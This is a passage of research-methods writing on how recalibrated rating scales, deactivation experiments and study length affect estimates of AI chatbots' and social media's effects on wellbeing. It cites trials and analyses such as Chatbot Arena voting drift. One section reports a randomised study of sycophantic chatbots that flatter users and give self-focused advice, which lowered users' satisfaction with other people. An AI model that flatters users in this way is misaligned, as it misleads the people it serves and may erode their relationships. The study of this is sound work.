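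### What the difference between two groups measures

Suppose the average score in group g is

R_g = a_g + b·W_g

Here W_g is the group's average underlying wellbeing, a_g is how generously the group grades, and b is how many points on the scale one point of wellbeing is worth. Subtracting the control group's score from the treated group's gives

R_treated − R_control = b·(W_treated − W_control) + (a_treated − a_control)

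The measured effect is therefore b times the true effect, plus any difference in how generously the two groups now grade. That difference is differential recalibration. We can also turn the equation round:

true effect = [measured effect − (a_treated − a_control)] ÷ b

*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) gives this formula for continuous outcomes whose measurement error depends on the treatment.

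Random assignment cancels drift that both groups share. If everyone becomes 0.2 points stricter over the year, a falls by 0.2 in both groups and the difference between them stays the same. Hedonic adaptation doesn't need to cancel, because it changes W and so belongs in the true effect.

A shared stretch changes the size of the measured effect but not its direction, and a true effect of zero still measures as zero. If the German life satisfaction scale has stretched by 54% since the early 1990s, b is now about 0.65, and a true loss of 0.3 points would appear as a loss of about 0.2.

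Differential recalibration doesn't cancel, and it can hide an effect or create a false one. In each row of this table, both groups start with a wellbeing of 7, b is 1, and the control group becomes 0.2 points stricter during the study.

| Case | True effect | Change in grading, treated | Change in grading, control | Final score, treated | Final score, control | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
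| Shared drift | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | −0.3 |
| A hidden loss | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0 |
| A false loss | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | −0.3 |

In the hidden loss, companion users see less of their friends and become less happy, but they come to expect less from a week, so they score the same as everyone else. In the false loss, their lives are as good as before, but they have become harder to please, so they score lower. A researcher who sees only the scores can't tell the false loss from the real one in the top row. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

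The error can be larger when the treatment stretches the scale for only one group. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, simulated this with a trial of iron supplements that raised haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. If the readings were 5% too high in both groups, the estimated effect rose only to 7.2. If they were 5% too high in the supplement group alone, it rose to 13.3, because the extra 5% applied to the whole haemoglobin level (about 120) and not just to the effect. With the same one-group error, nearly half of the simulated trials would find a significant benefit even if the supplement did nothing. By the same arithmetic, if an AI companion made its users' scores 5% lower at every level of wellbeing, a group with a true average of 7 would appear to lose 0.35 points.

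Even if a treatment doesn't change how people convert their wellbeing into scores, the scores can mislead when that conversion isn't linear. Suppose everyone counts each point of wellbeing above 7 as half a point on the scale. An AI companion lifts Ben's wellbeing from 4 to 5, which adds a full point to his score. It also lowers Ana's from 10 to 8.5, which takes 0.75 off her score. Their average wellbeing falls by 0.25, but their average score rises by about 0.13. Goff (2022), in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, shows that researchers can use scores from a randomised study to determine the direction of the effect if it is the same for everyone. If a product helps some people and harms others, they may not be able to tell whether average wellbeing rose or fell.

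### When a treatment changes the grading

Random assignment balances people's reporting functions at the start of a study. Goff points out that they stay balanced only if the treatment doesn't change them, and that researchers have to judge this case by case. For example, an experiment that gave some people more schooling would fail this condition if education changed what they meant by an eight out of ten.

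The Tongan migrants may be a real example. If life in New Zealand changed what the steps of the ladder meant to them, the lottery could not correct for that, because only the winners moved.

A treatment can change how accurately people report their wellbeing, as well as the standards they judge it by. Aiken and West (1990), in *Invalidity of True Experiments*, describe biases that affect everyone at the start and that the treatment then reduces. People may not understand what they are rating, may avoid admitting how distressed they are, or may exaggerate their problems to get the treatment. A companion chatbot could easily reduce such biases. After a month of talking to it about their evenings, someone who had never thought of themselves as lonely might answer the loneliness scale more accurately and so get a worse score.

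*Characterizing Measurement Error in Dietary Sodium in Longitudinal Intervention Studies* reports that, in diet trials, the error in measures of salt intake can differ by treatment condition and change over time. A urine test can provide a separate check on how much salt people eat, but there is no such test for life satisfaction.

Without an independent check, researchers can still calculate how much recalibration would fully explain a result. When b is 1, that amount equals the measured effect. For yes-or-no outcomes, VanderWeele and Li use ratios. Suppose 24% of companion users and 20% of the control group say they are often lonely, which is a ratio of 1.2. For recalibration to explain all of this, the companion must make people at least 1.2 times as likely to say they are often lonely when their actual loneliness is the same. That is a modest requirement. An unmeasured difference between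 the groups, such as one group having more people who live alone, would have to be considerably stronger to produce the same ratio. Random assignment deals with such differences on average, but it doesn't rule out recalibration, which could produce the same ratio with a weaker effect.

### Shared drift on Chatbot Arena

Researchers can rarely observe standards drifting while the thing people are judging stays the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found such a case on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, calls it a tie or says both are bad. The site then shows the models' names.

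Many of the models on the site were published as fixed versions and never changed. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes cast on pairs of these models between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

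Visitors' views about which model was better stayed steady during 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The rankings were less steady in 2023, when the site had few visitors.

Some of the rise could have come from new visitors who were harder to please, but the same voters also became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some may be households or offices. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote. A shift to harder questions could also explain part of the rise, because it was somewhat smaller for easy requests in English (1.30 points a month) and the data don't include the text of the requests.

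Meanwhile, the models on the site improved a great deal. An average model from August 2024 should score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" rose from 19.4% to 20.6%. This looks like the Easterlin paradox, except that here we can check what people were rating.

Chen and colleagues used a method much like a control group to remove the drift. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated how much harsher voters had become each month, using only votes on pairs that didn't include that model. They then subtracted that estimate from the model's own results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Most of the drift was therefore shared across models, and comparing one model with others over the same months removed it.

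This evidence covers how people judge AI answers, but not how they judge their lives. A person can become stricter about computer code without becoming stricter about their marriage. We also can't tell from the votes whether people demanded more of an answer or just read it more closely and noticed more mistakes.

A control group may not always work this well. The models on the site shared a pool of voters, so a change in the voters' standards affected all of them. In a trial of an AI companion, the two groups contain different people, and only one group uses the companion. If experience with AI raises people's standards, the two groups' standards will diverge.

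The same data contain a hint of this. Within a given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to say that both answers were bad. But they chose to vote that often, and people who enjoy comparing chatbots may have been pickier to begin with.

### Less satisfied with other people

A three-week trial of sycophantic AI, which readily affirms what users think, shows how hard it is to rule out differential recalibration. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship.

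People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 on a 7-point scale) than those who talked to the neutral one (5.70), a difference of 0.20 SD. The researchers had planned to examine this, but it was not one of their main outcomes. They detected no difference in how much time the two groups spent with others.

If b is 1, a differential shift of 0.19 points would account for the whole result. A shift that size would occur if about one person in five answered a point lower without being any less happy with their friends. With roughly 340 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.33 points, so a shift of only 0.05 points would make it include zero.

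Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised people's standards for human relationships by giving them understanding without effort. Another of their experiments supports this. After one conversation, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected it to take 0.18 SD more effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative than people who had talked to a neutral one did.

But people's conversations with friends may also have become worse. The sycophantic chatbot gave more self-focused advice, and its users were more inclined to follow it. Someone whose chatbot agrees that they don't have to help a friend move house might refuse, and then have an awkward dinner with that friend. They would spend the same amount of time together but enjoy it less, so the result for time spent with friends can't rule this out.

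Two other findings count weakly against this explanation. The researchers detected no fall in how understood people felt by other humans, but the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.07 SD, so there could still be a fall as large as the one in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more in a conflict. That experiment tested a single conversation, and twelve conversations might have a different effect.

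### What the mediation analysis can establish

The researchers also used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the gap between how understood people felt by humans and by the chatbot. People felt more understood by humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. They estimated that this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. How understood people felt by the chatbot did not explain the difference on its own.

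This fits the idea of a higher bar, but it is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial because the trial randomized which chatbot each person got, not how large their gap was. Someone who has a row with their partner in the second week will feel less understood by humans and less satisfied with their social life. The gap and the satisfaction score would then change together even though neither caused the other.

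The analysis could produce a similar figure even if nobody compared their friends with a chatbot and something else made them less satisfied. Suppose satisfaction rises by 0.4 points for each extra point of feeling understood by humans, and feeling understood by a chatbot has no effect on it. If the two feelings are unrelated and vary equally between people, satisfaction will be 0.2 points higher, on average, for each extra point of gap between them. The sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.43 points, so the analysis would attribute 0.43 × 0.2 ≈ 0.09 points of the lost satisfaction to the narrower gap, close to the actual estimate of 0.08.

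If people did make that comparison, they may have rated their friends lower because they felt let down by them, in which case W fell. Or they may have enjoyed their friends' company as much as ever but given it a lower number because they now knew how attentive a listener could be. The mediation analysis would produce the same result in both cases. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in mood between the three chatbots, so any disappointment was apparently too small or too narrow to affect how people felt in general.

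### Asking both groups about the same fictional person

To correct for differential recalibration, researchers need to estimate a_treated − a_control. They can do this with anchoring vignettes, in which everyone rates the same fictional person. If two groups rate that person differently, they are probably using the scale differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed the method for comparing countries.

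A trial like the one on sycophantic AI could include this item:

*Maria talks to a close friend most weeks. The friend listens, but sometimes changes the subject or tells Maria she is wrong. How satisfied is Maria with her conversations with friends?*

If people with the sycophantic chatbot rated Maria 0.19 points lower than people with the neutral one did, stricter rating standards could explain the whole difference in satisfaction. If both groups gave Maria the same rating, the difference would more likely come from a change in people's own friendships.

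Researchers need at least two vignettes to detect a stretch. Suppose the control group gives a happier character an 8 and a lonelier one a 4, while the companion group gives them 7.4 and 4.2. The companion group puts the characters 3.2 points apart instead of 4, so its scale is 0.8 times as sensitive. On that scale, a 6.6 means the same as a 7 in the control group, because 7.4 − 0.8 × (8 − 7) = 6.6. If the companion group's own average is 6.6 and the control group's is 7, the apparent loss of 0.4 points comes entirely from the scale.

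One of the method's two assumptions is response consistency, which means that people use the scale for Maria in the same way as for themselves. This assumption would fail if a chatbot made people expect more from their own friends but not from other people's. Both groups would then rate Maria the same, and researchers would wrongly conclude that nobody's standard had changed.

Vignette equivalence means that everyone pictures the same situation. The economist Angus Deaton doubts this, because people differ in how much they sympathise with a fictional person and may fill in missing details from their own lives. Random assignment should make these ordinary differences about equal in both groups, but it doesn't balance differences that the AI creates. People who have an AI companion might assume that Maria has one too, and so think she is less lonely.

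Clear instructions may reduce the problem. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) describes each character's career, relationships and fitness, and asks participants to judge how satisfied the character is by the character's own values. This makes it easier for participants to picture the same life, but they still have to decide which number fits it.

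### How dark is this circle?

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, propose a broader set of calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Some are vignettes, such as short descriptions of how well someone remembers things. Others are unrelated to wellbeing. In one, respondents see a grey circle and answer "How dark is this circle?" on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone sees the same circle, so respondents have no missing details to fill in, though screens differ in brightness.

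The researchers tested the questions on 3,358 people recruited online. For each person, they estimated a shifter, which is the tendency to give higher or lower numbers than average, and a stretcher, which is how much of the scale the person uses. These correspond to a and b. People who rated the pictures higher also tended to rate their own wellbeing higher, but the correlation was only 0.12. For the vignettes it was 0.39, either because vignettes capture more of how people grade their lives or because people projected their own lives onto them.

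To check the method, the researchers asked people their height in ordinary units and on the 0 to 100 scale. Adjusting for each person's use of the scale brought the two answers closer together. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, a set of public reviews of the work, Kaiser calls it a major methodological innovation but wants tests on more diverse and reliable samples.

In a trial, calibration questions could catch a change that affects all of a person's answers. Suppose a cheerful companion chatbot makes people give higher numbers to everything, so its users rate the circle 62 and the control group rates it 60. Then perhaps 2 points of any difference in wellbeing, also rated from 0 to 100, come from how people use the scale. If the chatbot also makes people happier, their wellbeing scores will rise by more than 2 points, and the real gain will remain after the correction.

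This correction assumes that people use the scale for circles much as they do for their lives. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the differences in how people use scales are common to all kinds of question, which leaves two-fifths that questions about circles would miss. They would probably miss a higher standard for friendship, because talking to a flattering chatbot wouldn't change how dark people rate a circle. The researchers also found that groups can agree on items they rate around 70 and disagree on items they rate around 55, so a trial should use calibration questions whose typical answers are close to the wellbeing scores being corrected.

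With only a few questions, the correction is too noisy to apply to one person. This noise matters less in a trial, which compares group averages.

### Asking both groups to rate the past again

A then-test is easier to interpret in a randomised trial than in a study of users alone. At the end of the trial, researchers could ask everyone, "Looking back to the week before the study, how satisfied were you with your conversations with friends and family?" Because assignment was random, the groups' true averages for that week should be almost equal. If the treated group now rates that week 0.3 points higher than the control group does, its members have either become more generous in their ratings or misremember the past differently.

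Suppose it is the former, and the two groups' final scores are equal. The measured effect is 0, the differential shift is +0.3, and b is 1, so the true effect is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, as in the hidden loss above. A control group removes any memory error that both groups share, which a then-test given only to users cannot do. If everyone remembers the past as 0.12 points worse than it was, the error cancels with a control group.

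Random assignment doesn't cancel the drift if the AI changes what people believe about their past. Companion users may assume that the companion has helped and remember having been lonelier before. People in the control group received nothing, so they have no reason to assume they've improved. It would help to give them an activity they also expect to benefit from, so that both groups are equally inclined to remember an improvement.

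The three methods detect different changes:

| What the AI changes | Grey circle | Vignette about Maria | Then-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People give higher numbers to everything | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| People expect more of all friendships | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| People expect more of their own friends only | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| People misremember life before the AI | Not affected | Not affected | Mistakes it for a new standard |

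If the circle ratings match but the vignette and the then-test both show a shift, the AI has probably changed how people judge friendship. If only the then-test shows a shift, people may be judging their own friends by a new standard or misremembering the past, and the researchers would need other evidence to tell which.

All of these corrections treat a changed standard as an error in the score, but a higher standard can also make people unhappy. Suppose researchers used vignettes and found that the whole 0.19-point difference in the sycophancy trial came from a higher standard. The corrected effect would be zero, but some people might really be less happy with their friends and wish they were talking to the chatbot instead.

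Chen and colleagues face a similar choice with ratings of AI, since users' needs may really have grown. They recommend reporting one measure that holds the standard fixed and another that lets it move. A trial could likewise report that satisfaction with friends fell by 0.19 points by people's current standards and did not change by their old ones. It could then look for signs that the higher standard was making their lives worse, using mood ratings taken while they are with friends or records of how often they call them.

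## What does taking the technology away reveal?

Trials that give people an AI product need volunteers who don't already use one, who are becoming scarce. Researchers can instead run a deactivation experiment, in which they randomly assign some current users to stop using it for a time.

A deactivation experiment avoids part of the drift problem. In the hidden-loss history, Ana's wellbeing fell from 7 to 5 over the year, but she came to grade two points more generously and still answered 7. Suppose she now gives up her companion and her old life returns at once. Her wellbeing goes back to 7, and by her new standard she answers 9. Another user, whose year went the same way, keeps the companion and answers 7. Both grade by the same drifted standard, so the 2-point difference is the loss that neither had noticed. Unlike in a then-test, Ana doesn't have to remember life without the companion,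 because she is living it when she answers.

Her old life may not return at once, though, because friends who drifted away over a year may take months to win back. She may also miss the companion in the meantime. The experiment shows only how she is after a few weeks without the companion, but to measure its effect on her, we would need to know how she would be now if she had never downloaded it. The break may also change how she grades her wellbeing (differential recalibration).

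### Four weeks without Facebook

Economists have run the largest of these experiments on social media, where recommender systems choose much of what people see. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 Facebook users in autumn 2018 and asked how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. About 61% asked for less than $102. The researchers paid a random group of these people $102 to deactivate for the four weeks, while the rest deactivated only for 24-hour breaks.

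The break freed an average of an hour a day. People said they spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. An index of wellbeing, which included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 SD compared with the control group.

Participants also answered short daily text messages about how they felt, and the improvement in those answers was too small to distinguish from zero. Noise could explain why the two measures differ, but so could people's beliefs about the break. About 80% of the treated group thought the break had been good for them, and that belief can influence a summary judgement more easily than a rating of the present moment.

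The researchers also tested whether the break changed how much people valued Facebook. In October, once people knew which group they were in, the researchers asked how much money they would want to stay off Facebook for four weeks starting in early November. They asked again just before those weeks began, by which time only the treated group had spent a month off Facebook. Relative to the control group, the treated group lowered the amount it asked for by $14 to $18, or up to 14%.

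People would presumably have lowered their price much more if the break had shown them that Facebook was making them miserable, but they also use Facebook for reasons other than to feel good. By the end, the treated group knew less about the news (by 0.19 SD) and had become more likely to agree that people would miss Facebook if they used it less. Prices are also easy to sway. The treated group asked for much more for the second month than for the first, apparently in part because they had just seen the $102 offer.

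### A larger test with Instagram

Two of these researchers later led a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The team worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone was offered money to take a break, the six-week and one-week groups had less reason to answer differently simply because they had been asked to quit.

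Afterwards, people rated how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks. Those who gave up Facebook for the full period scored 0.060 SD better on the combined index. The gain for Instagram was 0.041 SD, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes. It was larger among women aged 18 to 24 (0.111 SD), but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

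These effects are small. People answered on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time", and the average change was 0.038 points. This is equivalent to one person in 26 going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The scores would change by the same amount if that person felt no happier but had begun to rate an equally happy month as "often" instead of "sometimes".

The researchers also tracked app use on some participants' phones. People who gave up Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, and people who gave up Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps. It does not show what would happen if young women spent that time offline. A trial that blocked ChatGPT but left people free to use Claude or Gemini would likewise provide little evidence about life without AI.

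### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided that problem by blocking 36 web addresses of AI assistants. Their 625 participants were American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had held an account for at least a month, and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

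The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day. They balanced the groups on how heavily and for how long people had used ChatGPT. A browser extension blocked the assistants and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which also includes conversations on a phone. It could not detect someone using a different assistant on their phone, so the researchers relied on people's own reports for that.

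Participants completed one survey before the break and four during the two weeks. They also sent eleven short daily reports on their mood, work and time with others. Two weeks after the break ended, 442 of them answered a follow-up survey. The table shows the differences between the two groups, adjusted for participants' starting levels.

| Outcome | Effect of giving up AI (SD) | Statistically significant? |
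|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
| Time spent socialising (daily reports) | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew |
| Time spent working (daily reports) | −0.05 | No |

The p-value for loneliness during the break implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to about twice the estimate. There was no detectable change in mood or general wellbeing during the break or two weeks later.

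Zhao and colleagues think assistants answer questions that people would otherwise ask each other, which reduces the contact that prevents loneliness. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may phone their mother, and the call may turn to other things. Of the treated group's written responses, 7.7% mentioned asking people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 18.8% described seeking more interaction in general. About 42% of responses described better social interactions, and a similar share described little or no change.

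Unlike the survey of Character.AI users, this experiment can show which came first, because the researchers chose at random who gave up AI. They also asked participants how many people they had dealt with that day. A changed standard for friendship should affect that answer much less than it affects a rating of loneliness. The increase in contact is therefore some of the best evidence that people's lives changed as well as their scores.

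Loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts for longer, but daily minutes of AI use made no detectable difference. Perhaps people gradually stop asking others for help, so how long they have used AI matters more than how much they use it each day. That would fit the slow loss in Ana's hidden-loss history. But the researchers could not randomise when people opened their accounts, and early ChatGPT users may differ from later ones in other ways, such as having colleagues nearby whom they could easily ask instead.

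### Could the experiment itself have produced the result?

Participants knew how long they had agreed to go without AI, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, Allcott and colleagues checked for this by asking people whether they thought the researchers had an agenda. About 62% thought not or were unsure, and the results did not differ significantly among those who thought the researchers wanted to show that Facebook is bad for people. Zhao and colleagues' results also don't look like the product of a general wish to please the researchers, since people reported no better mood. But someone who guessed the study was about social life might have changed only their answers about it.

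People's reports of their later use give more reason for caution. At the follow-up, the treated group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group (by 0.43 SD), but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the recorded difference was small and far from significant. The records are imprecise and leave out other assistants, so people may well have been telling the truth. But the Facebook experiment had a similar gap. A month after the study, the treated group reported using the mobile app 23% less, while among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's settings, the reduction was only 8% and not significant. People who have just given something up for weeks may like to think they have changed, and that could also affect how they rate their social lives.

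Treated participants were also more likely to complete the final survey of the break (85.9%, compared with 74.3% of the control group), probably because they could earn an $80 bonus, while control participants could earn less than $6. If people with busy social lives found the surveys tiresome and only the larger bonus kept them in the study, the control group would lose some of its least lonely members. The treated group would then seem less lonely by comparison, even if giving up AI had no effect.

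If the bonus only ever kept people in, about 13.5% of the treated people who finished would have dropped out if they had been in the control group. For dropout alone to create a gap of 0.10 SD, these people would have to end up about 0.7 SD less lonely than the other treated finishers, after adjusting for starting levels. That is a large difference, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it could explain part of it. The researchers found similar results when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out, though this method can correct only for differences they had measured.

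Nearly a fifth of the treated participants who finished the experiment broke the rules at some point, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller than that of a complete break. Everyone in the experiment was also willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people most dependent on it probably refused to take part, as they probably did in the Facebook experiments.

### What a short break can't undo

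Even a perfectly run two-week experiment could point in the wrong direction. Suppose the comfort Ana gets from her AI companion raises her wellbeing by 0.5 points whenever she has it, but over the years using it has led her to lose friendships that added 2 points. Overall, it has made her 1.5 points worse off. When she stops using it, the comfort disappears at once while the friendships recover slowly, so the experiment could make the companion look beneficial.

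| Time without the companion | Friendships recovered | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 10% | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Three months | 50% | 1.0 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| Two years | 100% | 2.0 − 0.5 = +1.5 |

After two weeks Ana feels worse, and both she and the researchers might conclude that the companion was good for her. But if she had adapted to the companion, she would also feel its absence more sharply at first, as in the earlier example of a company shutting it down.

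A break can also make a product look worse than it is. Some people enjoy the first days because they are a novelty, or make a special effort to see friends because they know the break will soon end. If that explained Zhao and colleagues' results, the difference between the groups should have shrunk as the novelty wore off. Instead, the gap in time spent socialising widened by 0.024 SD a day. It couldn't have kept widening at that rate for long, because it would have exceeded 2 SD after three months. The experiment therefore doesn't show where the gap would have settled.

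The follow-up is also hard to interpret. If AI makes people lonelier and both groups had gone back to using it as before, the difference in loneliness should have started to shrink. But it was 0.16 SD, no smaller than during the break. People may have kept up the contacts they had renewed, or they may have used AI less, as they reported. A lasting change in how they judged their social lives would also produce the same scores.

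The break itself could have caused such a change. After two weeks without an assistant that answers instantly, a friend who replies the next morning may seem less slow. People would then rate their friendships higher even though their friends behaved no differently. Recalibration could also make people report more loneliness. Someone who had been counting ChatGPT as company might stop doing so during the break, which would hide part of the benefit of stopping.

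Researchers could check for both by giving the two groups anchoring vignettes and a then-test at the end of the break. They could also offer to pay people in the treated group to continue the break. Those people would have recently lived both with and without AI, although they would have lived without it for only two weeks.

### When everyone else still has it

A deactivation experiment takes the product away from one person while their friends keep it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters for social media. A student without Instagram may miss invitations and jokes because everyone else is on it. Instagram then seems valuable partly because being the only one without it is unpleasant.

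Suppose Ana's wellbeing depends on her friends' choices as well as her own:

| | Friends use the app | Friends don't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana uses it | 5 | 4 |
| Ana doesn't use it | 3 | 7 |

If only Ana gives up the app, her wellbeing falls from 5 to 3, so an experiment would find that the app adds two points. If everyone gives it up, her wellbeing rises from 5 to 7. She is right both to keep using the app while her friends do and to wish it didn't exist.

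Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and tested for it in experiments with college students, using real incentives. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm to non-users, both platforms made the students worse off. According to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026), many of the students used platforms they wished didn't exist.

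This may be one reason people in the 2018 experiment still wanted a good deal of money to stay off Facebook after a month away that most thought had been good for them. Allcott and colleagues warn that their results for Facebook and Instagram could change if many people deactivated together.

AI assistants probably create less of this pressure, because people don't miss social events by not using ChatGPT. But widespread use could still make it harder for a person who stops to get help from others. Zhao and colleagues' participants could turn to relatives and colleagues. In an office where everyone has got used to asking an assistant, coworkers may no longer expect questions or have time for them. If the whole office took a break, people might start asking each other for help again, but there could also be harms, such as slower work. An experiment in which only one person stops would miss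 both effects.

### Australia's restriction on under-16s

Researchers can study what happens when a whole group stops using a technology by looking at a law that restricts it for all of them at once. On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children and parents just before that date and again about three months later. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65% thought the restriction had not affected them.

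This is weak evidence about social media, because most children who had accounts kept them. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with at least one account on a restricted platform fell only from 52.4% to 42.1%. Children who still had accounts most often said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age. In a separate study that followed 408 adolescents over a similar period, more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms (Xinhua, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, 2026). That figure is higher partly because it covers older children and includes those who used someone else's account.

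With so little change in use, a real benefit could easily be too small to detect in the average. Suppose losing an account improves a child's wellbeing by 0.1 SD, more than either of the large experiments found for adults. If about 10% of children lost their accounts, the average would rise by 0.01 SD. CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* reports that the main analysis included 803 children. If their answers in the two surveys correlated at 0.6, the average change would have a margin of error of about ±0.06 SD, six times the 0.01 SD rise.

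There were signs of the collective change that individual breaks can't produce. The share of children who said that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that kids without it are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If these declines continue, children without accounts may feel less excluded, and even those who never had one could benefit. Children also used messaging platforms and online games more often, so some activity moved elsewhere. It doesn't seem to have moved to AI chatbots, since *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no significant change in children's use of them.

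The evaluation has no comparison group of similar children unaffected by the law. Its first survey came at the end of the Australian school year and its second came early in the next one, so a change in mood could reflect exams, holidays or a new teacher. The regulator planned another survey for November and December 2026, which would at least allow a comparison with the first survey at the same time of year. But by then the children will be a year older and may judge their lives differently. Researchers could avoid some of this age effect by comparing 13-year-olds in 2027 with different children who were 13 in 2025.

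People's own reports of the restriction's effects are more favourable. In FOSI's *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026), a majority of parents and children reported positive outcomes for children's mental health, although half the children had kept at least some of their social media accounts. Parents and children may have noticed something that eSafety's questions missed. But parents who have heard for months that social media harms children may also see an improvement because they expect one, much as Ross's students assumed that their study-skills course had worked.

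Outages and shutdowns of AI products could provide similar natural experiments. They would affect even users who would never accept $40 a week to stop, and would take the product away from their friends and colleagues at the same time. But studying an outage of a few hours would mostly measure inconvenience. When a company retires one model, it usually offers another, so users lose a familiar companion but still have AI. A permanent shutdown would be more informative if researchers were already surveying the product's users and a comparison group. The surveys would need to continue long enough to separate the first weeks of missing the product from users' lives after they adjust.

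## How long and how large must a study be?

How long a study must survey people depends on how fast the effect builds up. Suppose an AI companion makes its users 0.1 SD unhappier each year they use it. After five years they will be half an SD unhappier, several times the effect on wellbeing in any of the deactivation experiments. After four weeks they will be less than 0.01 SD unhappier. Short chatbot trials, such as the three-week *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* and the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, could detect a large benefit that arrives quickly, but not a loss that grows this slowly.

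### Why four weeks is too short

Zhao and Edland (2021), in *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept*, give a formula for the number of people a trial needs when it compares rates of change. The formula treats each person's wellbeing as a straight line over time, with some error in every score. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_b² + σ_e²/S) ÷ δ²

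Here δ is the difference in yearly slope that the study should be able to detect. The variance of people's true slopes, σ_b², measures how much people differ in how fast their lives improve or worsen, and σ_e² is the error variance of a single score. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

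S measures how widely the surveys are spread over time. For m equally spaced surveys over D years,

S = D²m(m + 1) ÷ (12(m − 1))

Because D is squared, a study that lasts half as long has a quarter of the spread.

To detect a loss of 0.1 SD a year, we set δ to 0.1. An error variance of 0.5 means that half the variation in scores is noise, which is about right for a life satisfaction question if people's answers two weeks apart correlate at only 0.5. A slope variance of 0.05 means that people's true slopes have an SD of about 0.22 a year. With five surveys, the formula gives these numbers:

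| Length of study | S | σ_e²/S | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 0.0037 | 135 | 212,000 |
| Three months | 0.039 | 12.8 | 20,100 |
| Six months | 0.156 | 3.2 | 5,100 |
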